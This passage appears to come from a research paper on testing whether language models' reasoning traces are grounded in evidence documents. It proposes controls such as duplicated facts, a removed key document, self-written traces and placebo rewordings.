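| Writes from document 2, answers from the trace | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Writes from memory, answers from the trace | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Writes from document 2, rereads it to answer | Strong | Weak | Strong |
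| Writes from memory, answers from document 2 | Weak | Weak | Strong |

A test of grounding should separate the first and third rows from the other two, but a step-edit score would group the first two together. Existing evaluations already report some links separately. *CASE*, by Wang and colleagues, has three scores for how much the answer depends on the trace and one for how much it depends directly on the instruction, but none for how much the trace depends on the evidence.

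Some cases should contain the same fact twice. The trace should then change only when both copies are removed, so a test that reports "not grounded" after one is removed has failed. Masking can't show which copy a model read, so a test meant to identify the source needs another kind of ground truth. Finding the copies can be partly automated. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues with three models, masking the copies found by a program produced 78% of the extra effect of masking every annotated copy.

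Other cases should leave out the key document. If the model still writes that the plant is in Norway, the statement came from memory or a guess, and the test should not count it as grounded. This control takes little effort, and it would expose any score that depends only on how confident or well connected a trace sounds.

The validation should use traces the model wrote itself, because the filler results changed so much when the model wrote its own explanations. It should also include wrong answers, reported separately from correct ones, so that a test can't succeed just by detecting mistakes. Finally, it should include harmless rewordings of the documents, like the placebo edits Pan and Pan build into their arithmetic tasks. A test that reacts as strongly to these as to a changed fact is measuring the model's sensitivity to wording.
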